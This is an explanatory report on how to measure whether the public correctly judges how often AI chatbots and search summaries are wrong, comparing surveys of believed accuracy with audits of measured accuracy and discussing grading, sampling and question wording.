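# Measuring and Tracking Whether the Public Knows How Often AI Is Wrong

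## What it means for the public to be calibrated about AI errors

People are calibrated about AI when their beliefs about how often it is right are accurate. This now matters in practice because so many people ask everyday questions of chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer in conversational text. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% use chatbots, most commonly to search for information, and that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

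A voter in Arizona might learn after election day in November 2026 that officials could not verify the signature on their mail ballot. Arizona lets voters fix this, so the voter asks a chatbot how long they have, and it answers five business days. That used to be the rule for elections that include a federal office, but a newer law set the limit at five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 elections. Election day is Tuesday 3 November, so the calendar days run out on Sunday the 8th and the business days on Tuesday the 10th. A voter who believes the chatbot and turns up on Monday is too late. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots a question about this procedure in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Seven of the 12 answers were out of date or false, and only Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the old deadline.

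Whether the voter phones the county office before relying on the answer depends largely on how often the voter thinks such answers are right. That figure is the voter's believed accuracy: the percentage of AI answers that a person thinks are right, for a named task and product. Measured accuracy is the percentage that turn out to be right when somebody checks them, for the same task, product and date. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two:

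accuracy gap = believed accuracy − measured accuracy

The gap is positive when a person overestimates AI and negative when they underestimate it. Across all the ordinary voter questions that de la Fuente and colleagues asked in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Someone who believed the figure was 90% would have a gap of +19 points, and someone who believed it was 50% would have a gap of −21 points.

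AI researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its expressed confidence matches its accuracy. Even if a model is calibrated in this sense, the public could be badly wrong about how often it errs.

### Trust, belief, reliance and worry

Much polling on AI measures something other than how accurate people believe it is. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) measures trust in a chatbot run by the federal government. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is about the heads of AI companies, whom a person might distrust while thinking well of their products.

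Trust, as polls measure it, is a person's stated willingness to depend on AI. It can be judged too high or too low only by comparing it with AI's accuracy. Reliance is acting on an AI answer, regardless of how much a person says they trust it. Worry about AI's effect on society is a judgment about jobs, privacy and many other things, and it may have little to do with whether a chatbot gets a deadline right. The same person can be high on any of these and low on another.

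People can say they trust an AI system completely without believing that it is always right. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's "hallucinations", output that is false but plausible. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80% when the answer has to be correct. The two figures reflect how willing this person was to depend on ChatGPT in each case, and neither is an estimate of how often it is right.

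A person can also believe AI is very accurate and still never rely on it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, includes a respondent who would never rely on AI in a legal dispute because it "is not always reliable". This reason is consistent with believing that AI is right 60% of the time or 98% of the time. A cautious person who believes 98% might still refuse to rely on it if one error could lose the case.

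The opposite combination, reliance with modest belief, seems common among people who get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Of those who ever do, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, yet they still use chatbots for news. Some of them no doubt check what they read. The 57% also doesn't measure how accurate people believe chatbots are, because "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred.

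Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also the most pessimistic. Of this group, 48% expect a negative effect, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. These group figures do not prove that the same young people both use AI and worry about it. But a translator could plausibly use a chatbot every day, think it is right 95% of the time, and worry about AI for that reason.

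Researchers also mix up these terms. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne twice, once as finding that 66% of employees "rely on" AI output without verifying it and once as finding that 66% "trust" it without checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, distinguishes them better. Its questionnaire has separate ratings for how believable, accurate and trustworthy AI answers are, and other items on how often people verify them. But its rating of how accurate AI seems is not a percentage, so researchers cannot subtract measured accuracy from it.

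### Weather forecasts and autopilots

Weather forecasters have long checked stated probabilities against outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them, so a single dry day can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Brier (1950), writing at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, said that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. In its usual form, the score now named after Brier is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one, and lower scores are better.

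*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments with working forecasters in four National Weather Service offices. *Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviews research on how well different kinds of people assess probabilities. Its 1981 version describes weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and notes that they typically have several years of practice. They also learn by the next day whether it rained. Chatbot users seldom get such quick feedback. The Arizona voter discovers the error at the counter, but someone who asks about the history of a town may never discover it, so it would be rash to assume that people become calibrated about AI simply by using it.

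Research on automation covers the case where a machine gives the answer and a person decides whether to step in. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people trusting machines too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

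Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something, such as a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place trust in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Believed accuracy belongs at the start of this chain, trust in the middle and reliance at the end. One step does not always lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

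Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with capability. In the election test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61%. A person who believed 75% of the answers from each would have poor resolution. Trust can also have functional specificity, which means that it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole system. Accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, so a user with high functional specificity would trust them to a different degree in each language.

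Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a chart with capability on one axis and trust on the other. This scheme is hard to apply to surveys because trust on a five-point scale and capability in percent have different units. Nobody can say whether "somewhat trust" is too much for a chatbot that is right 71% of the time. The main reason to ask about believed accuracy is that it has the same unit as measured accuracy.

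### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to over-reliance, which is following AI when it is wrong. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. It leads to under-reliance, which is rejecting AI when it is right.

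One decision is not enough to diagnose overreliance on AI or aversion to it. If AI is right 95% of the time on some task and checking takes an hour, a perfectly calibrated person may skip the check and occasionally follow a wrong answer. Someone else may know AI's accuracy exactly and still prefer a human adviser who is right less often, so a person can be averse to AI without misjudging its accuracy. The evidence on aversion is mixed, since in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice to a human's.

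How people describe themselves is a poor guide to either tendency. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

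The same kind of experience can also affect people's trust very differently. When Ryser and colleagues asked how hallucinations had affected trust in AI, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The participants were volunteers, many of whom were recruited through a university and LinkedIn, so these shares describe only them, not the German-speaking public. Some of those who lost trust had apparently not heard of hallucinations until they saw the example in the questionnaire. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure, though a single example, which is good evidence that errors happen, gives almost no evidence of how often they do.

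### Why an average is not enough

Suppose that measured accuracy on some task is 75%, but half the public believes it is 95% and the other half believes it is 55%. The average belief is 75%, which is correct, yet every person is wrong by 20 percentage points. People who believe 95% will act on answers they should have checked, while people who believe 55% will discard good answers or spend time rechecking them.

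| What people believe, when measured accuracy is 75% | Average accuracy gap | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes 75% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half believe 95%, half believe 55% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Everyone believes 85% | +10 points | 10 points |

Judged by the average gap, the public that uniformly believes 85% does worse than the divided one, though each of its members is closer to the truth. The algebra is short. Write *b* for a person's believed accuracy and *a* for measured accuracy. Then

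average of (*b* − *a*)² = (average *b* − *a*)² + variance of *b*

The right-hand side is 0 + 400 for the divided public and 100 + 0 for the public at 85%. A pollster who publishes only the average belief lets readers calculate the first term but not the second.

In practice, *a* also differs from person to person because people use different products. A GPT-5.5 user who believed that 89% of its English election answers were correct would be calibrated, while a Muse Spark user who believed the same of Muse Spark would be 28 points too high. Misjudgments can also cancel out within one person. A bilingual voter who believed that 63% of answers were correct in both languages would be right on average, but 8 points too low for English and 8 too high for Spanish. Telling which answers are wrong is a separate ability, called discrimination, and someone who knows the correct figure for a task may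 still lack it.

### No single accuracy figure

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. In the same year Muse Spark twice gave the date of the American midterm elections as 4 November, a day late. Neither fact helps much in predicting the other, so people who generalize from one of them will misjudge AI, overestimating it on ordinary questions if they go by the proofs and underestimating it on hard ones if they go by the wrong date.

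The figures vary even within one subject. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, and about 64% of the answers about elections had no factual error. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 88% of the English answers were neither outdated nor inaccurate, but only 71% were also complete. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that for some voter questions, 100% of the answers were free of error but still left out things a voter needs. Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions and products, and from whether a correct but incomplete answer counts as right.

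Small changes in a question can also affect whether an AI's answer includes important information. In Utah, a mail ballot without the four-digit identification number can still count, because officials can check the signature instead. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the fallback. They ran each question once. They also chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so voters elsewhere may well get better answers.

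We can check people's beliefs about AI accuracy only by asking a question specific enough to have a true answer. "How accurate is AI?" is too broad. A specific enough question would be "Of 100 answers that the free version of ChatGPT gives this month, in English, to questions about voting in Arizona, how many are right?", although the answer may change if OpenAI changes the model or Arizona changes the law.

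## Measuring how often AI is right

A pollster who finds that people think 75% of chatbot answers are right needs a measured accuracy to compare with that figure. Measured accuracy depends on which product is tested, on which tasks, with whose questions, what counts as an error, who grades the answers, and the date of the test. Different choices can yield figures more than 60 percentage points apart, even from the same set of graded answers.

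### The product and its version

Products that share a brand name can differ in accuracy. Google's Gemini is a chatbot, but it is also the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, which makes its accuracy 72%. The article also reports that when the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, which search the web before answering, 91% of the answers were right. The two tests may not have used the same questions, but Google also says that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone.

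Companies often reserve their stronger models for subscribers, so free and paid products with the same name can differ too. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, compares two rounds of tests six months apart. In each, the BBC graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The share with no significant problem rose from 49% to 63%, but the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the free versions were weaker, the technology improved by more than those 14 points. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

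The free version with default settings is the natural choice for a survey of the general public, because that is probably what most people use.

### Whose questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so anyone can repeat the test. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The test was the same both times, so the rise wasn't due to easier questions.

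Benchmark questions tend to be hard, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. OpenAI picked questions for SimpleQA that its GPT-4 model had trouble with. Oumi's test included questions such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum (AI Overviews answered 1987, a year late). A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Correcting the answer key would address only the first objection. The 91% doesn't measure the share of AI Overviews that are right in everyday use, which could be higher or lower.

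Developers can also train a model on a public test, by accident or on purpose. A product that searches the web might find the answer key while taking the test. The sign of either problem is a much higher score on the public questions than on new, unpublished questions of the same kind and difficulty. To check for this, an auditor has to write such questions, keep them private and replace any that leak.

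Some audits use questions closer to what people ask. The EBU and BBC chose 30 questions from searches that their audiences had made, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of the four assistants in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. The assistants may have had better material than they would for an ordinary user, because each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

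Some audits use questions designed to provoke errors. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, based questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results matter to people who come across such stories, but few everyday questions start from propaganda, so they don't show how accurate AI is in general.

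Grading a random sample of real conversations would come closest to measuring how often AI is right in actual use. However, AI companies hold the conversations, and many include medical details or workplace secrets, so outsiders rarely see them. Real conversations are also hard to grade. Someone grading the answer to "Is this dose all right for her?" may know nothing about the patient, and a request for a birthday poem has no right answer. A pollster could ask respondents to donate their last ten conversations and compare their beliefs about AI with the accuracy of the answers they received, but respondents would probably hold back the most private ones.

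Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, partly avoided the privacy problem by using the lists of trending searches that Google publishes. They ran 55,393 of these searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. The searches are real, but about half were about sports and only 278 were about health. Trending lists capture sudden rises in popularity, so they miss questions that people ask at a steady rate all year, such as how long to boil an egg.

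### Weighting the tasks by use

An overall accuracy figure depends on the mix of tasks it covers, because AI is better at some tasks than others. Suppose half of all use is simple lookup, 30% is advice and 20% is specialist questions.

| Task | Share of use | Measured accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 50% | 95% | 47.5 points |
| Advice | 30% | 85% | 25.5 points |
| Specialist questions | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
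| All use | 100% | | 87% |

The use-weighted accuracy is 87%. Accuracy on a benchmark made only of the specialist questions would be 70%. Someone who believes that 80% of answers are right underestimates AI's accuracy by 7 points compared with the use-weighted figure, but would seem to overestimate it by 10 points compared with the benchmark.

Researchers need to measure the weights as carefully as the accuracies. If specialist questions grew to 30% of use and lookup shrank to 40%, overall accuracy would fall to 84.5% without any change in the AI. The overall figure should also weight each product by how much people use it. In *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organization Which?, Perplexity scored highest and ChatGPT second lowest, although almost half of the AI users in its survey used ChatGPT. A plain average across products would therefore overstate the quality of the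 answers people get.

An auditor who could draw answers at random from all use would not need to know the weights, because each task would turn up in proportion. For *n* answers of which a share *p* is right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 answers and *p* = 0.87, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2 points. The auditor would have to grade 4,000 answers to halve it.

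The formula works only if each answer is an independent draw, which is not the case when an audit reuses a few questions many times. The EBU and BBC graded 2,709 answers to only 30 questions. The share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If accuracy were 80%, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points if answers to the same question were independent, and about 14 points if they were always right or wrong together, because the audit would then amount to 30 observations. The real margin would be somewhere in between if the 30 questions were a random sample of news questions, but they were not.

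### What counts as an error

The journalists in the EBU and BBC audit rated each answer on accuracy (including that of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing, and context. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. One serious error was ChatGPT's statement in late May 2025 that Francis was still Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

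The figure that the EBU and BBC put first is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. When they included smaller issues, the 45% became 81%. They also published counts for the main accuracy question, which leaves misquotations aside. All this allows at least four measured accuracies for the same answers:

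| What a right answer must avoid | Answers that are right | Accuracy gap of someone who believes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Significant factual inaccuracies | 81% | −6 points |
| Significant issues of any kind | 55% | +20 points |
| Any factual inaccuracy | 50% | +25 points |
| Any issue at all | 19% | +56 points |

The same belief is slightly pessimistic by the first standard and far too optimistic by the last. Most people who call an answer right probably mean something near the first standard, under which a missing link doesn't count against the answer. A survey could make the standard clear by defining a right answer, for instance as one with no mistake or omission that would mislead the person asking.

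The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. Gemini did worst overall, largely because of poor sourcing, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. Copilot was next worst, at 37%. But on the main accuracy question, Gemini did best, with significant problems in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the others.

If the error rate drops steeply when the auditor counts only serious errors, as it does here from 81% to 45%, the higher figure probably includes partial errors counted as whole ones. Readers have reason to suspect the same of any error rate reported without a definition of severity.

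Omissions cause the most trouble. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgment. A health answer, for example, may leave out the symptom that means the reader should go to hospital.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians wrote scoring criteria specific to each question. An answer gains points for content it should include and loses points for misleading or harmful content.

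The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, 21.6% of those for completeness and 38.2% of all points. But 93.4% of overviews passed a general check for factually incorrect information where the criteria included one. Most of the difference comes from omissions, since 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for errors in what they said. HealthBench also favors longer answers than AI Overviews usually give, which lowers their scores further.

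The 93.4% figure is too high, however. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. Even among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made one. But when a question called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of the overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

Scores in points can't be used directly to calculate an accuracy gap, because earning 54% of the accuracy points does not mean an overview is right 54% of the time. The nearest usable figure is the 77.8% of overviews that avoided the harmful claims physicians had foreseen, but it covers only questions where physicians foresaw such a claim.

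Counting claims instead of answers creates a similar problem. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that Google cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked consistent support: 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted them and 1.4% had conflicting support. Although about 97% of claims did not outright contradict the cited pages, the 2,609 that did could have appeared in up to 35% of overviews. The share would be lower if some overviews contained more than one of them.

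These figures also measure whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so they can't substitute for a measure of accuracy. A cited page can be wrong, and a true claim can have an irrelevant link. In Oumi's February test, the cited websites did not fully support 56% of the correct answers. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest.

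### Who grades

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many auditors use AI to do it. Agnoli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' criteria. On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, its agreement with physicians was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68, so GPT-4.1 was about as good a grader as another physician. But if physicians disagree this much about whether an answer meets a criterion, grading more answers cannot establish the accuracy of health answers to within a percentage point or two.

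To see whether cited pages supported the overviews, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a program from Oumi. They hand-checked 100 statements, and HallOumi agreed with people on 81. That sounds high, but since both sides judged more than half of the statements supported, they would have agreed on about 51 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (81 − 51)/(100 − 51) ≈ 0.61

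A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. People judged 67 of the 100 statements supported and HallOumi judged only 54 supported, so the choice of grader changed the result by 13 percentage points.

If the errors of a grader are known, an auditor can correct for them. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 statements that people judged supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that people judged unsupported (9.1%). Across the full audit it passed 47.1% of statements. If *s* is the share that people would have passed, then

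0.471 = 0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*)

and *s* is 56.7%, the corrected figure that Agnoli and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%, mainly because they hand-checked only 100 statements. A larger hand-graded sample would narrow it at little cost compared with grading everything by hand.

Xu and colleagues got much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.94 between two human graders, perhaps because they asked the narrower question of whether a single claim matched a text. But the AI that extracted the claims missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked those missed facts against the sources. AI graders may also make the same mistakes as the AI they grade. If both learned a mistake from the same web pages, the grader will mark it as right.

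Human graders have their own biases. The EBU and BBC hid the names of the assistants, so a journalist could not easily favor one of them. But the journalists worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for audiences, which might make the journalists strict with every assistant. Project teams then checked every significant issue the journalists reported. This would remove false alarms, but errors the journalists missed could more easily go undetected.

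An audit can detect unreliable grading by having two people grade the same random subset of answers without seeing each other's marks. If kappa is low, or if one grader passes many more answers than the other, the accuracy figure depends heavily on who did the grading. Readers can check this only if the audit publishes the comparison.

### The date, and asking more than once

A chatbot can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong seconds later. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random but favoring likelier ones, so a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Products that search the web may also find different pages each time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report,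 its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions. The chatbots were accurate on many, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's expected accuracy on a question as the share of its answers that would be right if someone asked it the question infinitely many times. The paper finds that a single try gives a poor estimate of expected accuracy. Among questions that a model got wrong on one try, expected accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%.

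Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and calculating the share of answers that are right. If the true share is 70%, 20 tries will usually give a figure within 20 percentage points of it, and 100 tries will usually give one within 9 points.

Asking each question several times also distinguishes products that score the same on a single run. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same 80% of questions right and repeats the same wrong answers to the rest, while another has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each try. Both will score about 80%. Users can catch many of the second chatbot's errors by asking again and seeing whether the answer changes, but this does not work with the first.

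For estimating overall accuracy, though, new questions are more useful than repeats. Suppose an auditor can grade 1,000 answers and the AI is right 87% of the time. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Asking 100 questions ten times each could give a margin as large as 6.6 points, if each question always gets the same result. A sensible design is to ask most questions once and repeat a random subset to see how much the answers vary.

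Repetition within a week can't account for changes in the product over the following months. The EBU and BBC collected their answers in May and June 2025. By the time they published in October, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July, and there seems to have been no later round. A pollster who used that audit to check today's beliefs would be comparing them with products that no longer exist.

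Such a delay can change the direction of the accuracy gap. If the public had believed throughout that 88% of AI Overviews were right on questions like Oumi's, it would have overestimated them by 3 points in October 2025 and underestimated them by 3 points in February 2026. If the model name in the audit differs from that of the model people were using at the time of the survey, the audit may be out of date. Since companies can also change a product without changing its name, an auditor should rerun some of the original questions during the survey. If the score has moved by more than the margin of error, the old figure is out of date.

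## Asking the public how often AI is right

To calculate an accuracy gap, a pollster also needs to know how accurate people believe the product is at the task in the audit. The direct way is to ask people how many of 100 answers they think are right, but pollsters seldom do this. They mostly ask how much people trust AI, or offer answer choices such as "most of the time". A few test what people know about how AI works.

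### Trust scales

A trust scale is a set of statements that people rate, usually by how strongly they agree, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best known, the Trust between People and Automation scale, in 2000. Its 12 statements are about an unspecified "system". One is that the system is reliable, and another is that it is deceptive.

Some people grow attached to chatbots, so newer scales also cover feelings. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, began with 72 statements, most of them from older scales, including the one by Jian and colleagues. They gave these to 1,546 people in China and the United States, kept 22, and tested those on another 1,426 people. The 22 statements form four groups: affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), competence trust ("The AI is reliable"), benevolence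 and integrity (such as whether AI would keep a secret), and perceived risk ("The AI is deceptive").

By the usual standards, this scale does well on validity, which is whether a scale measures what its makers intended. The same four groups appeared in both samples, and people with higher scores used generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). But researchers can establish both results without knowing how often AI is right.

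Only one of the 22 statements, "I can trust the information presented to me by AI", comes close to asking about accuracy. Someone who agrees might think that AI is right 80% or 99% of the time. The statement is also averaged with five others to measure competence trust, including one that AI works very quickly. If a person's rating fell by one point for information and rose by one point for speed, their average would stay the same.

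People who trust AI more can also be more likely to say it often makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. With other attitudes and use held constant, people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.3 times the odds of highly trusting its results, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it, and 2.6 times the odds of saying it makes mistakes often or very often. The estimate for trust is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 5.24). Still, a pollster who used trust as a stand-in for believed accuracy would probably have wrongly concluded that familiar people think AI errs less.

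### "Some of the time"

In April 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how much of the time they can trust AI "to provide correct information" (*How people are using AI while trust lags*, 2026). This question comes closer to measuring believed accuracy than a trust scale does, because its answers describe how often something happens. But people attach different percentages to the same phrase, so the table below applies two invented but plausible sets of percentages to Verasight's results.

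| Answer | Share of respondents | If people mean low figures | If people mean high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the time | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Some of the time | 50.8% | 25% | 50% |
| Most of the time | 28.6% | 70% | 90% |
| Just about always | 6.4% | 95% | 98% |
| Always | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Average believed accuracy | | 41% | 60% |

If an audit found that 50% of answers were right, the public would be underestimating AI by 9 points on the low figures and overestimating it by 10 on the high ones. The 2.6% who chose "always" were wrong, and so were the 11.6% who chose "none of the time", if they meant it literally. Even with an audit, nobody could say whether the other 86% were wrong.

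Kelley and colleagues asked how often generative AI makes mistakes, rather than how often it is correct. Of their respondents, 2% said never, 18% said rarely, and 70% said sometimes, often or very often. A person who thinks AI is right 95% of the time could fairly say both that it is correct "most of the time" and that it "sometimes" makes mistakes. The same belief could therefore make the public look confident in AI or wary of it, depending on which question a survey asks.

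The Center for AI Policy's *AP Poll Shows Americans' Ongoing Skepticism of AI* (2024) describes a poll about how often AI gives responses "based on factual information". In that poll, 8% of US adults chose "always" or "often". Seven months after the article appeared, 38% of Verasight's respondents said they could trust AI to be correct at least most of the time. The difference in wording probably accounts for much of the 30-point gap, though opinion might also have shifted in that time.

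Some pollsters ask people to rate accuracy itself, again in words. According to Healthcare Dive, 45% of people who use AI tools often or extremely often said the health information they got was highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who use them sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may be overconfident. They may also ask easier questions or use better products, or people who got bad answers may have stopped asking. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what percentage each group meant by "highly accurate" and how accurate the answers it received were.

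### Tests of AI knowledge

Unlike trust questions, factual questions about AI have correct answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults in which 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. In *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, a multinational study with 9,337 respondents, only 53% picked the right definition of an AI chatbot, and 43% thought that human intelligence powers it. The wrong options in the American survey, such as that chatbots mainly play video games, were easier to reject, so the higher score doesn't show that Americans know more.

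*U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an older test of 20 true-or-false questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Only 16% of 1,547 American adults passed, which took 12 correct answers. Someone guessing at random would have a 25% chance of passing. The lower pass rate suggests that many people held misconceptions, unless the test let them say they weren't sure.

None of these questions is about how often AI is right. A person can know that a chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data and conclude that it is right 40% of the time, or 95%. Such knowledge might help people estimate accuracy, but a pollster would have to ask the same people for an estimate to find out.

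### Three surveys that nobody can rank

Verasight's result looks less favorable to AI than a British survey from the same year. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that most people trust chatbots at least somewhat for information on each of five topics, from 63% for elections to 71% for public services. An American poll on health information looks less favorable than either. *Most Who Use Artificial Intelligence Doubt AI Chatbots Provide Accurate Health Information* (2024), from the health policy organization KFF, reports that 63% of adults were not confident in the accuracy of health information from AI chatbots, and 36% were.

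| | Enock and Margetts | Verasight | KFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2025 | 9–15 April 2025 | 3–24 June 2024 |
| Respondents | 2,002 UK adults, online | 1,000 US adults | 2,428 US adults, online and by telephone |
| Subject | Chatbot information on six topics | Information from AI in general | Health information from chatbots |
| Answer options | Four levels of trust | Five frequencies | Four levels of confidence |
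| Result | 63% to 71% trust it at least somewhat on five topics | 51% trust it to be correct only some of the time | 36% are somewhat or very confident that it is accurate |

In Enock and Margetts' survey, 67% of respondents trusted chatbots for health information at least somewhat, 31 points higher than the figure in the other survey that covered health. The samples and questions differed, so the gap doesn't establish that the British are more trusting or that trust grew in the 18 months between the surveys, though either might be true.

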